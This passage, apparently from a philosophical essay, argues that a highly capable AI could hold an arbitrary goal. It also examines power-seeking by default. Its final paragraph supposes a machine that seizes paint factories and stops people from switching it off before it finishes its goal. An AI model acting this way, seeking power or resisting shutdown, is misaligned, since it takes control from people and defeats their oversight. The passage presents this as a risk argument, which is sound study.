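Even fierce competition may not remove arbitrary goals. A machine that wants to save Pisans can study physics and acquire computers in order to save them, and may do so nearly as well as a machine that loves physics. The essay's author answers that what matters is whether the goal lasts through long reflection and changes in the machine's understanding. That could be true, but it needs evidence, and deciding where a copied person was born seems to take little effort. One machine might also defeat its rivals early and then face no competition. The author replies that it would still have to think hard to stay in control. That is true, but it could do so without valuing thought for its own sake.

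*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic to separate intelligence from values, because in living things the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is good reason to doubt that evolution would produce a brilliant animal that cared only about paperclips. But engineers choose what to train a machine to do, and the machine may never have had to feed itself or raise young. Evolution has also left people with many preferences they cannot explain, such as wanting their pain to be over.

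So it seems possible for a very capable agent to have an arbitrary goal, though nobody yet knows how likely that is. Others might have reason to resist such an agent even if its goal looked harmless. Bostrom argued that agents with many different final goals would want some of the same means, such as staying in existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the related argument that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. Walter is no threat to anyone with his pension and a paintbrush, but a machine with his goal and vastly more skill might take over the paint factories, and then stop anyone who tried to switch it off before it had finished. People would have good reason to stop it first, and they would have the same reason if it wanted to paint every bench.
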